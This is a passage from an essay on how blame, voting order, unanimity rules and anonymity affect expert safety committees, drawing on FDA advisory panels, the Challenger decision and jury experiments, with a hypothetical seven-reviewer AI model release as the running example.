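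In a survey, managers whose teams treated failure as something to learn from reported fewer defensive decisions, but a survey can't show which caused which. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports better evidence of cause, from an experiment that presented 315 managers with scenarios. Defensive decisions were more common when people did not feel safe speaking up and the leader also seemed inauthentic.

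A defensive decision can be risky. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer point out that an investor may buy an asset she thinks is overpriced because everyone else is buying it. She exposes her firm to a loss but protects herself, since nobody will single her out if the price falls. Whether fear of blame makes people cautious or reckless depends on what they expect to be blamed for.

### How blame can make a committee too cautious

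Drug reviewers have reason to fear blame for supporting a drug's approval. After the blood-pressure drug Posicor was linked to more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out members of the FDA's advisory committee according to how they had voted. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) uses the case to introduce a mathematical model of how such blame affects a committee.

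In the model, all members vote at the same time, and they all want good drugs approved and bad ones rejected.

- If the committee rejects the drug, she gains and loses nothing, and nobody learns whether it was good.
- If the committee approves a good drug, she gains *W*.
- If the committee approves a bad drug, she loses *C*. If she voted yes, she also loses *K*, the cost of blame.

Her vote affects the decision only if it is pivotal. But she risks blame whenever the committee approves a bad drug with her support, even if it would have approved the drug without her. She therefore votes yes only if

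*W* × P(pivotal and good) − *C* × P(pivotal and bad) ≥ *K* × P(approved and bad),

where P stands for probability, given her own reading of the evidence and a yes vote from her. As the committee grows, her chance of being pivotal shrinks towards zero, and so does the left side. The right side need not, because the evidence itself can mislead. Even if a thousand experts read the evidence perfectly, some of the drugs they approve will turn out to be bad.

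Suppose each member gains 100 points if the group approves a good drug, loses 100 if it approves a bad one, and loses a further 40 if blamed. The evidence is equally likely to favour approval or rejection, and in either case the choice it favours is wrong 10% of the time. Each member reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time, and the majority decides. The table shows the incentives of a member who thinks the evidence favours approval, if all her colleagues vote honestly.

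| Committee size | Chance that her vote is pivotal | Expected gain from voting yes, before blame | Expected cost of blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 19% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 2% | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| 101 | 0.001% | 0.0004 | 2.8 |

A member who favours approving a drug votes yes in a committee of seven, but in the larger committees she does better by voting no and letting her colleagues approve it. Her colleagues have the same incentive. However, if some of them also vote no, the vote becomes closer and each remaining yes matters more. The committee can settle into a pattern where members who favour approval vote for it only some of the time. Solving the model for this pattern gives the probability that the committee approves a drug when the evidence favours approval.

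| Committee size | No blame | Blame costs 40 | Blame costs 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 87% | 87% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 93% | 81% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 86% | 58% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 49% | 4% |

The committee can also get stuck with everyone always voting no, since no single member could then change the result.

Midjord and colleagues prove that, however small the blame, the chance of approval falls to zero as the committee grows without limit. Real committees are far too small for this result to describe them. In the example, enlarging the committee from seven to 25 members makes approval more likely, because the benefit of pooling opinions outweighs the fear of blame. At realistic sizes, the model predicts serious over-caution only if members care a great deal about blame.

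The proof also assumes that even many expert opinions don't always reveal the truth. If they did, moderate blame would do no harm, because wrong approvals would become rare as fast as pivotal votes did. The result still holds if each member's blame shrinks more slowly than one divided by the square root of the committee's size, but a fixed amount of blame split equally would shrink faster than that. Letting members share their information before the vote doesn't solve the problem, because they already agree about the drug and are only avoiding responsibility for it. Requiring unanimous approval can solve it, because every yes vote is then necessary and no member can rely on colleagues to approve the drug.

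The model's most questionable assumption is that nobody is blamed for wrongly voting no. In the published version, *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs* (2017), members are also blamed for voting against a drug that proves beneficial. The committee may then approve drugs too often or too rarely, depending on which kind of blame is greater.

The evidence from real panels is weak. Midjord and colleagues examined 174 votes by FDA advisory committees with between three and 26 voting members. The share voting yes was 1.3 percentage points lower for each additional member, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. After they adjusted for the committees' medical subjects, the difference was 0.9 points and could easily have been due to chance. On average, 64% of votes were for approval.

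### The Challenger teleconference

NASA's decision to launch Challenger shows how people can be more reluctant to stop something than to approve it. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning would be unusually cold at the launch site in Florida. They feared that cold O-rings would not seal properly and let hot gas escape. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

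NASA's rocket specialists attacked the recommendation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, officials later said they had not accepted it because the data "didn't hold together". Their objection had some basis, since O-rings had also suffered damage on one of the warmest flights. Thiokol then asked for a break to talk privately.

During the break, a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching and stopped when they saw they were persuading no one. The managers then polled only themselves. All four supported the launch, including Lund, who had first recommended against it, according to the Online Ethics Center. When the teleconference resumed and NASA asked whether anyone disagreed,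 nobody spoke.

Boisjoly later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund gave a similar account and said he only recognised the change days later.

The engineers could not prove it, although the flight records made a better case than the one they presented. The discussion had focused on flights with O-ring damage, which included both cold and warm launches. Almost all the flights without damage had been warm. All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the roughly 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 1 in 200. That is a strong reason to wait for a warmer day, though not proof beyond a shadow of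 a doubt.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the 53°F recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. William Lucas, who headed NASA's propulsion centre, said that the "reporting chain" had not required him to tell them. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is plausible, though the commission was judging with hindsight.

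### When damage becomes normal

Some psychologists have read the decision to launch Challenger as groupthink. In a 1996 book, Diane Vaughan instead attributed it to what she called the normalization of deviance. The O-rings were not supposed to suffer any damage. When they did, engineers at Thiokol and NASA studied the damage and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design.

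On Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's rules that evening. NASA's specialists always questioned contractors aggressively and demanded numbers. Normally this made launches safer because the contractor was arguing for a launch. This time the contractor was arguing against one, so the same demand favoured flying, and the burden of proof could shift without anyone deciding to shift it.

Her account helps explain the managers' confidence, but the poll still mattered, because the engineers no longer shared that confidence and their managers left them out of the poll. Including them would have put their objections on record that night. It would have done much less in earlier years, when many of the engineers had also accepted the damage.

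In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted images of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan assisted, found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. To get the images, they needed the very proof that the images were meant to provide. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven crew members, though nobody can be sure that images would have saved them.

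### The same reluctance under two defaults

A burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a group accepts a claim only if it is at least 90% sure, and its members think a shuttle launch has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. The group can't accept that the launch will be safe or that it will end in disaster. With the same evidence and beliefs, the shuttle stays on the ground if the people who want to launch must prove their case, but flies if the people who want to stop it must prove theirs.

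A written rule may not settle who has the burden of proof. NASA formally required approval for a launch, so the official default was not to fly. The night before the Challenger launch, it also asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing and sign it. But everyone was preparing for a launch that NASA had already postponed several times, and the people on the call between NASA and Thiokol treated refusal as the claim that needed proof. A company that requires four signatures before it releases a model could have the same problem if reviewers have to justify every refusal to sign.

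Blame tends to fall on whoever departs from the default. A drug panel that approves a dangerous drug can expect newspapers to name its members, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely learn that a committee vote kept it from them. At NASA, someone who stopped a launch on weak data faced an immediate argument with colleagues and customers, and if she was right, nobody would see the accident she had prevented. Doing nothing is safer for the individual in both cases, but it has opposite effects, keeping a drug off the market and allowing Challenger to launch.

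## Requiring each member to state a position

At the reviewers' meeting, the company took silence for consent. A rule requiring every member to state a position would have prevented that. The four doubters would have had to either write "hold it back" or sign a statement they didn't believe. None of them would have had to volunteer an objection, and each would have learned that others shared her doubts.

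The rule does not help when a reviewer never opened the test log, and it helps little when a reviewer has persuaded herself not to worry. Its effect also depends on how the group collects the positions.

| Design choice | What it should weaken | What it may cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members write a judgement before the discussion | Conformity, and the slow loss of private doubts | Members defend what they wrote |
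| Members vote at once instead of in turn | Following the first speakers | Nobody can learn from a colleague's vote |
| Members sign their votes | Diffusion of responsibility | Fear of blame |
| Members vote anonymously | Fear of disapproval and blame | Nobody answers for the result |
| Members give reasons | Agreement that rests on very little evidence | Members drop worries they can't yet justify |
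| Nobody may abstain | Leaving the decision to others | Members who don't know have to guess |

These entries are mostly inferences from research on how groups go wrong. Researchers have tested the timing and order of statements much more directly than the other choices.

### Writing a judgement down first

The best-known test of timing is Deutsch and Gerard's line-matching experiment, in which students conformed less if they first wrote down their own answer. The experimenters varied what happened to the written answers. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students repeated the others' wrong answer.

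| Before seeing the others' answers, the student | Face to face | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote nothing | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each round | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Wrote on a sheet, signed it and handed it in | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Even writing on the pad helped, although the students knew nobody else would see what they wrote. Deutsch and Gerard thought it kept the students from misremembering their first impression after they saw the others' answers. This matters for a committee because a reviewer who has slowly lost her doubts may forget how strong they were.

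Signing the sheet did not make students less likely to give in. Face to face, those who signed gave in slightly more often than those who threw their sheets away, the opposite of what the experimenters had predicted. The experimenters suspected that students with unsigned sheets still felt watched because what they had written in ink was hard to take back. Each version had only 11 to 13 students, so the difference between signed and unsigned sheets is not very reliable, but the difference between writing and not writing is large.

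The students also matched some lines from memory, which made them less certain. Those who began with the memory rounds gave in an average of 5.7 times over the whole experiment, compared with 4.1 for those who began with the lines in view. People who had given in once seemed to find it easier to do so again. A panel with several questions might therefore do better to start with one its members feel sure about, though nobody seems to have tried this with a real panel.

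This evidence comes from people whose first answers were correct because the lines were easy to match. Writing an answer down makes people more likely to keep their first impression, whether it is right or wrong. In a hidden profile, where the deciding facts are scattered among the members, first impressions are wrong and the group needs its members to change their minds.

### Hearing preferences too early

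If the seven reviewers write down their views and then read them out, they all know each other's views before the discussion begins. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, found that this knowledge makes it harder for groups to solve hidden profiles, which are problems where members can identify the best option only by pooling information that they hold separately.

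In three of the four experiments, participants worked alone on written material about job candidates. Some first learned which candidate the other group members supposedly preferred. Everyone then received all the information the others held, which was enough to identify the best candidate. Those who had learned the others' preferences identified that candidate less often. They had paid less attention to the new facts, and Jarrett (2010), in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that they also did worse on a memory test. It made no difference if one of the supposed colleagues favoured the best candidate. The fourth experiment used real discussions among 180 students in groups of three, and the groups that began by exchanging preferences again did worse.

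The participants seem to have listened less once they thought they knew how things stood. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt also tested whether people who heard disagreement were defending their own choice, and ruled that out as the cause. The harm came from hearing other people's positions, so a reviewer who writes down her own view and keeps it to herself should avoid that harm.

Stating a position may also lead a member to favour information that supports it. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) asked 120 students to choose between two applicants for a job at a travel agency, then gave them three more sheets of information. Taken together, the sheets always favoured the applicant the student had not chosen. The students tended to rate facts more highly when they fitted their choice.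 This bias was stronger among students who believed that most of their group agreed with them, and those students were less likely to switch to the better applicant.

Every student in that experiment stated a preference at the start, so it can't show whether stating a preference causes more bias than merely having one. I would guess that it does, especially if the statement is public, but a reviewer who has read the test results will have formed a view even if nobody asks her to write it down.

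The two lines of research are compatible if group members write down their judgements privately, pool and discuss their facts, and only then reveal their positions. This sequence is an inference, since neither team tested it as a whole.

### What speaking in turn does to the evidence

Many committees collect positions by asking each member in turn. This is risky even if nobody fears disapproval, because it can start an information cascade, in which people follow earlier statements and stop adding their own evidence. In a 1992 paper that helped found this line of research, the economist Abhijit Banerjee wrote that using others' decisions makes a person's own choice "less responsive to her own information and hence less informative to others".

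Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of the seven reviewers reads the evidence correctly two times in three. They speak in turn and give only a verdict.

- The first reviewer reports what her own evidence suggests.
- If the second reviewer's evidence points the other way, the two readings cancel out. Assume that she then goes with her own.
- If the first two agree, the third has two readings against her one, so she sensibly agrees with them whatever her own evidence suggests. Her verdict adds nothing, which leaves the fourth reviewer in the same position, and so on to the seventh.
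- If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the position of the first.

The first two reviewers are both wrong one time in nine, and all seven then get it wrong. They disagree four times in nine, and the next two may then start a wrong run in the same way. The chance that one of the first three pairs starts a wrong run is 18.2%. The majority can also be wrong if all three pairs split and the seventh reviewer is wrong, which adds 2.9%, for a total of about 21%. If the reviewers vote at the same time, the majority is wrong only when at least four misread the evidence, which happens about 17% of the time.

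| Procedure | Majority is wrong | Vote is unanimous | Unanimous votes that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer alone | 33% | – | – |
| Seven in turn | 21% | 56% | 20% |
| Seven at once | 17% | 6% | 0.8% |

The last two columns are more worrying than the difference of four percentage points, which is not huge. When the reviewers speak in turn, more than half of all votes are unanimous, and a fifth of those are wrong, because a unanimous vote reflects only two people's evidence. An outsider who sees seven signatures will assume they represent seven independent opinions. In a typical wrong unanimous vote, three or four of the five later reviewers have their own evidence that the group is wrong.

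Adding members doesn't help much if they speak in turn, since the error rate never falls below 20% however large the group is, but it does make errors rarer if everyone votes at the same time.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, know how reliable the others are, and consider both kinds of error equally bad. Small details can change the result. If a reviewer who is torn tosses a coin instead of trusting her own evidence, the figure for speaking in turn rises from 21% to 29%. If all seven rely on the same faulty test report, they will be wrong together a third of the time under either procedure.

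For a real committee, the most important assumption is that members hear each other's verdicts without the reasons. If each reviewer described her evidence, later speakers could weigh it, and a final vote could draw on all seven readings. The error rate would then return to 17%, even though the reviewers had spoken in turn. This is the best argument for requiring members to give reasons as well as positions.

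But requiring reasons can also discourage members from raising concerns. A reviewer who is vaguely uneasy about a model may find it easier to write "safe" than to explain herself, much as Thiokol's engineers struggled to justify a worry they couldn't quantify. A form that accepts "these tests don't tell me enough" as a reason would reduce that problem.

### The FDA changes how its advisers vote

The FDA's advisory committees are the best field test of these ideas. Outside experts discuss difficult applications for drugs and medical devices, usually for a whole day, and then vote on the agency's questions. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn, and each explained their vote. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chairman called on one member to vote first, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

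In August 2007, FDA advisory committees began voting simultaneously, mostly by electronic button. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that early votes might sway later ones, "perhaps even subconsciously". The guidance advises chairs to draw out every member's views before the vote and to stop all discussion during it. Someone then reads out each member's name and vote, and members may explain their votes.

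*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, covering 1,091 questions. Members voted unanimously on about 45% of questions before the change and 26% after it. When the researchers adjusted for differences in the products, questions and committee members, the fall was smaller, from 45% to 32%.

The natural explanation is that members had been following one another. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) tried to measure how often this happens, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions. In their statistical model, some members rely only on their own assessment and others also consider earlier votes. They estimated that about half of the members were willing to follow earlier votes, but that only 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way had she not heard her colleagues.

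The two figures are compatible because most members who were willing to follow already agreed with the votes before theirs. With about 13 votes per question, 9% is about one herd vote per question. One changed vote can turn a 12–1 result into a unanimous one, but it will rarely reverse the outcome. The average majority was only slightly larger when members voted in turn (87%) than when they voted at once (84%).

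A lone dissent can still matter. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that the FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of those with only a majority. Some of that gap must exist because unanimous cases are clearer, but officials very likely pay some attention to a dissent too.

Newham and Midjord estimate that temporary members, whom the FDA invites for their knowledge of a particular topic, were more willing to follow earlier voters than regular members were (55% compared with 38%). If so, voting in turn wasted some of the temporary members' expertise. Regular members may have been harder to sway because they had more practice at these meetings.

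### How the discussion changed

The voting rule may affect more than herding, because it could also change what people say in the discussion before the vote. A member who expects to hear her colleagues vote before she does can stay quiet during the discussion and learn from their votes. If everyone votes at once, the discussion is her last chance to find out what they know.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* tested this using software that places words of similar meaning close together, and measured how widely the words of each meeting were spread. Discussions became more varied after the change. The share of questions that mentioned a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, members' speaking time became more equal, and the quieter members spoke relatively more. The paper estimates that the broader discussions account for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity.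 After accounting for the discussions, the remaining effect of the voting rule was too small to distinguish from zero.

That doesn't rule out herding, because the remaining effect could be anything from zero to quite large. Discussion and voting also changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Newham and Midjord's estimate has the opposite weakness, because their model leaves out any change in the discussion, although it also uses the exact order of votes within a meeting. Members probably did herd, and the discussion probably changed too.

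If the discussion effect is real, the chair should announce the voting method at the start. FDA members knew the procedure in advance and could prepare for it. A simultaneous vote announced only at the end of the day would still prevent herding, but the announcement would come too late to improve the discussion.

Better discussions should lead to better advice, and there is some evidence that they did. The researchers followed 215 drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. Boxed warnings are the strongest warnings the FDA puts on a drug's label.

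| What happened later | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug left the market over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug approved without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| Drug approved with a boxed warning received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change and 67% before, so they had not simply become more cautious. But the newer drugs had spent less time on the market, and when the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

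Even that result has another possible explanation, which is that the whole agency became more alert to safety. Vioxx, which the 1999 committee had discussed, left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and in 2007 Congress responded with a law that, among other things, tightened the rules on committee members' conflicts of interest. From the figures in the table, 39% of the earlier drugs carried a boxed warning from the day of approval, compared with 53% of the later ones, which left fewer dangers to discover afterwards. Either the committees or the FDA's own staff may have spotted those dangers. Every committee changed its procedure at the same time, so none kept the old one for comparison.

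### Who speaks first

Voting simultaneously doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first in the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a 2013 paper by David Broniatowski and a colleague, examined only the non-unanimous votes of a panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, including at meetings where the panel voted simultaneously.

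This is nearly the reverse of what a cascade would produce, since late speakers should join the majority. Leaving out unanimous votes may explain some of the difference, because a complete cascade ends in a unanimous vote. The early speakers may also have set the terms of the discussion and won over the undecided before the later ones spoke. Either way, a chair could easily change who speaks first from one question to the next, though nobody has shown that this improves decisions.

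### The committees in 2026

FDA still lists the 2008 guidance on its *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents* page. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) describes voting as simultaneous and electronic, usually with discussion afterwards. The committees still disagree in public. In July 2026 one voted 8–6, with one abstention, to make two unapproved peptides easier to obtain (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). Government scientists had warned that the substances had not been shown to be safe or effective (AP, 2026). In June another committee had unanimously supported a flu vaccine from Moderna (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

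The FDA now asks for these votes much less often. It held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Robert Califf, the commissioner under President Biden, had already pushed for fewer votes at meetings. Other FDA officials argued in 2024 that votes make a committee's view clearer (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*).

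As FDA commissioner, Marty Makary partly replaced the agency's advisory committees with panels of scientists he picked himself, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. FDA officials told GAO that such panels fall outside the law on advisory committees, which requires open records (*FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026). Officials can easily avoid a rule that makes every member state a position if they can choose whether to call the meeting, who attends and what to ask.

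### Names on votes

The FDA combined simultaneous voting with signed votes. It rejected secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held each opinion. That makes sense because the agency has to weigh a cardiologist's view of a heart drug differently from a statistician's. Because the votes are signed, members also can't use anonymity to avoid responsibility for them.

Requiring each member to state a position exposes them to blame. The model of over-cautious drug committees assumes that members fear having their names attached to a bad approval. In a company, fear of blame may instead favor approval, if a reviewer expects more trouble from delaying a release than from approving it. Having to sign would then put pressure on the people the rule is meant to help.

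A possible compromise is to collect a first judgement anonymously and a final one with names. Four doubters would learn from the anonymous count that there are four of them, which would make signing less frightening. The anonymous round should come after the members have pooled their facts, for the reason Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found. This proposal is a guess about how the findings combine, and anonymity is weak in a group of seven, where colleagues can often recognise one another's concerns.

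### Abstaining, and the duty to rule

FDA advisers may abstain but rarely do. Abstentions made up 2.5% of the votes in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*.

Allowing abstention can improve a decision. Suppose five of seven reviewers are right two times in three and the other two know nothing about the question. If those two abstain, the majority is wrong 21% of the time. If the rule makes them vote and they guess, the majority is wrong 25% of the time. In 1996, the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer similarly showed that a poorly informed voter in an election can do better by leaving the decision to people who know more.

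Members may also abstain because they are afraid to take a position. A reviewer who believes that the model is dangerous can abstain and tell herself that she didn't approve it. But if the model will be released unless the group votes to stop it, her abstention makes the release more likely.

Courts require judges to decide the cases before them. Since 1804 the French Civil Code has made it an offence for a judge to refuse to decide a case on the grounds that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Lawyers call such a refusal a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". A judge can always rule, even on poor evidence, because the burden of proof determines who wins.

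Many expert bodies have no rule for how sure a member must be before voting yes, so members set their own thresholds. Newham and Midjord estimate that FDA advisers, on average, voted yes only if they thought a favourable answer was at least 58% likely to be right. Consumer representatives required 67%, and patient representatives 49%. Two members could therefore agree about the evidence and still vote differently. Asking each reviewer how likely she thinks it is that the model is dangerous, as well as whether to release it, would show whether the reviewers disagree about the risk or about how much risk to accept.

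A group can fail to reach an answer even when every member has to state a position. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. Its judges must vote for or against and cannot abstain. They split seven to seven, and with the president's casting vote the court declared that it could not definitively say whether such use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. A safety panel could likewise vote unanimously that it needs more evidence, and what happens to the model in the meantime would then depend on the default.

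### Delphi

The Delphi method is the most developed procedure for collecting positions from every expert. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer devised it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The experts never meet. Each answers a questionnaire privately, an organiser circulates a summary of the answers, usually with the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. There are typically two or more rounds. The experts stay anonymous to one another, which removes most of the pressure to please a senior colleague.

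In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. At first the highest estimate was 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. People also converge when they drift towards the average for no good reason, so the narrower range doesn't by itself show that the estimates improved.

Delphi groups have done fairly well in tests of accuracy. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individuals' separate answers in 12, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Most of these experiments used students and questions with known answers.

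Delphi shows participants each other's positions before they have finished thinking, the same thing that harmed the groups with hidden profiles. An organiser could reduce the risk by circulating only facts and reasons in the first round and adding the estimates later. Delphi is also slow. Reviewers with a release on Friday might not have time for three rounds of questionnaires, but they could manage one private round before the meeting.

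### The comparison nobody has made

Hardly any research has examined rules that require members of safety oversight bodies to state a position. The FDA's advisers had to vote or openly abstain both before and after 2007, so the studies of them compare two versions of the rule. All of Deutsch and Gerard's students also had to give an answer. None of this work compares a committee that requires positions with one that lets its members stay silent, which is the comparison that matters for the seven reviewers.

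The case for having the rule at all is therefore an inference, but a fairly strong one, because pluralistic ignorance depends on people misreading silence and the rule removes the silence. It is less clear how long the benefit would last. Members of a permanent committee who have to sign a form every week may start ticking "safe" out of habit, and the FDA's meetings are little guide to whether they would, because they are occasional, public and day-long.

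The rule would at least have made the company aware of members' doubts about the Friday release. If the four doubters had answered honestly, the vote would have been four to three for holding the model back. With only three doubters, the release would have gone ahead, but the minutes would have recorded their objections and reasons.

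## Consensus, unanimity and published votes

A four-to-three vote against the Friday release would stop it only if a majority is enough to block it. If the company held a model back only when all seven reviewers objected, one satisfied reviewer could send it out over six objections. If it released a model only when all seven approved, one doubter could stop it. How members vote also depends on the voting rule and on whether they expect other people to read their votes.

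### Why members may not use a veto

Letting any reviewer block a release can make mistakes more common, even though it seems cautious. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed how this can happen with juries, where conviction often requires every juror's vote. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror who wants the right verdict should decide how to vote as if they will. In that case, the other eleven have apparently seen enough to convict, so her own doubts are probably mistaken. When every juror reasons like this, several can vote guilty despite their doubts, each relying on the others.

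Suppose the company releases a model only if all seven reviewers approve. The model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each reviewer reads the evidence correctly two times in three. Releasing a dangerous model is as bad as blocking a safe one, and the reviewers don't talk to each other before the vote.

- If everyone voted honestly, a reviewer who saw a warning sign would know that her veto mattered only when the other six had all seen signs of safety. Six reassuring readings against one worrying one make the odds 32 to 1 that the model is safe, so she should approve it.
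- If everyone approved whatever they saw, the six approvals would tell her nothing. She should then trust her own reading and use the veto.
- The stable pattern lies in between. Let *s* be the chance that a reviewer who sees a warning sign approves anyway. She approves a safe model with probability (2 + *s*)/3 and a dangerous one with probability (1 + 2*s*)/3. Six approvals exactly balance one warning sign when ((2 + *s*)/(1 + 2*s*))⁶ = 2, which gives *s* = 0.70.

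Reviewers who see a warning sign therefore approve the model 70% of the time. Under majority rule they have no such reason to ignore their own evidence, because a reviewer's vote decides the outcome only when the other six split evenly.

| Reviewers | Dangerous model released if all must approve | Safe model held back if all must approve | Chance of either error under majority rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
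| 3 | 16% | 54% | 26% |
| 7 | 22% | 52% | 17% |
| 25 | 24% | 50% | 4% |

With seven reviewers, the veto rule lets through more dangerous models than majority rule and blocks far more safe ones. With three, it at least lets through fewer dangerous ones. If the company instead needed all seven votes to *stop* a release, the two error rates would swap, and it would release 52% of dangerous models.

These figures depend heavily on treating the two errors as equally bad. Suppose the reviewers think releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. A reviewer who sees a warning sign now approves only 6% of the time. The veto rule lets through about 0.1% of dangerous models but holds back 93% of safe ones. Requiring six approvals out of seven would lead to slightly less expected damage than the veto rule. Reviewers would then have good reason to vote honestly,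 and the company would release 0.7% of dangerous models and hold back 74% of safe ones.

That fits a 1996 result by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks. As Breitmoser and Valasek summarise it in *The Value of Consensus* (2017), a committee of limited size makes full use of its members' information only if the voting rule gives them reason to vote honestly. No single voting rule is best for every panel, because the right threshold depends on how bad each error would be.

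### The jury experiment

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument with groups of three or six. The groups decided by majority or unanimity, with or without deliberating first. Each participant received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. When groups had to be unanimous and could not deliberate, participants whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict about a third of the time in groups of three and nearly half the time in groups of six.

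The theory predicts 31% and 65%. It is close for the small groups, but people in the larger ones trusted their own clue more than it predicts. At the predicted rate, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant 19% of the time, while at the rate in the experiment it would do so about 7% of the time. Members did neglect their veto, but not enough to confirm the warning that larger juries convict more innocent people.

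Deliberation removes most of the problem. According to Breitmoser and Valasek, unanimity and majority rule gave similar results in experiments where participants could hold a straw poll or chat before voting. Members who have pooled their evidence do not need to guess what their colleagues' votes imply. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument therefore applies mainly to panels that collect approvals by email without meeting. The seven reviewers did meet, but since nobody raised a doubt, they learned no more about one another's evidence than if they had voted by email.

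### When members answer for their own votes

Unanimity can even be the better rule if members expect blame for voting yes, because no member can then leave the yes votes to her colleagues. Majority rule also gives a member who fears blame a reason to mislead her colleagues during the discussion. She can say the evidence looks favourable so that they pass the proposal, and then vote no herself.

Breitmoser and Valasek tested this in the laboratory. Everyone in a group gained if it chose the correct option, but each participant also earned a bonus for personally voting for one particular option. Under majority rule, an estimated 20% to 26% of participants tilted their messages towards the other option while voting for the one with the bonus. Under a consensus rule, which required all members to vote the same way, an estimated 0% did this. Participants also told the truth more often, responded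 more to one another's messages and were more likely to reach the best decision than under majority rule.

Two features of the experiment made consensus easier than it is in most committees. A correct decision was always worth more to each participant than the bonus, which may not be true for someone who fears for her job. The group also could not get stuck, because everyone voted for a certain option if even one member favoured it.

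Consensus also makes a decision harder for outsiders to judge, because seven approvals may come from people who checked the evidence or from people whom management chose for their compliance. *When consensus acquits* argues that complete agreement is itself a reason for distrust when someone may have captured the panel. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, which by tradition acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict.

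Suppose that one panel in 20 is captured and always approves. The other panels each have seven independent reviewers who vote at the same time and are right two times in three. If half the models deserve approval, these honest panels approve unanimously about 3% of the time, and 64% of all unanimous approvals come from captured panels. If the evidence were clear enough for each honest reviewer to be right 95% of the time, that share would fall to 13%, so unanimity is suspicious mainly when the question is hard.

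### The WHO's divided committees

The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes an emergency committee of outside experts when an outbreak may threaten several countries. The committee advises the Director-General on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. He makes the final decision, and no emergency is declared unless he acts.

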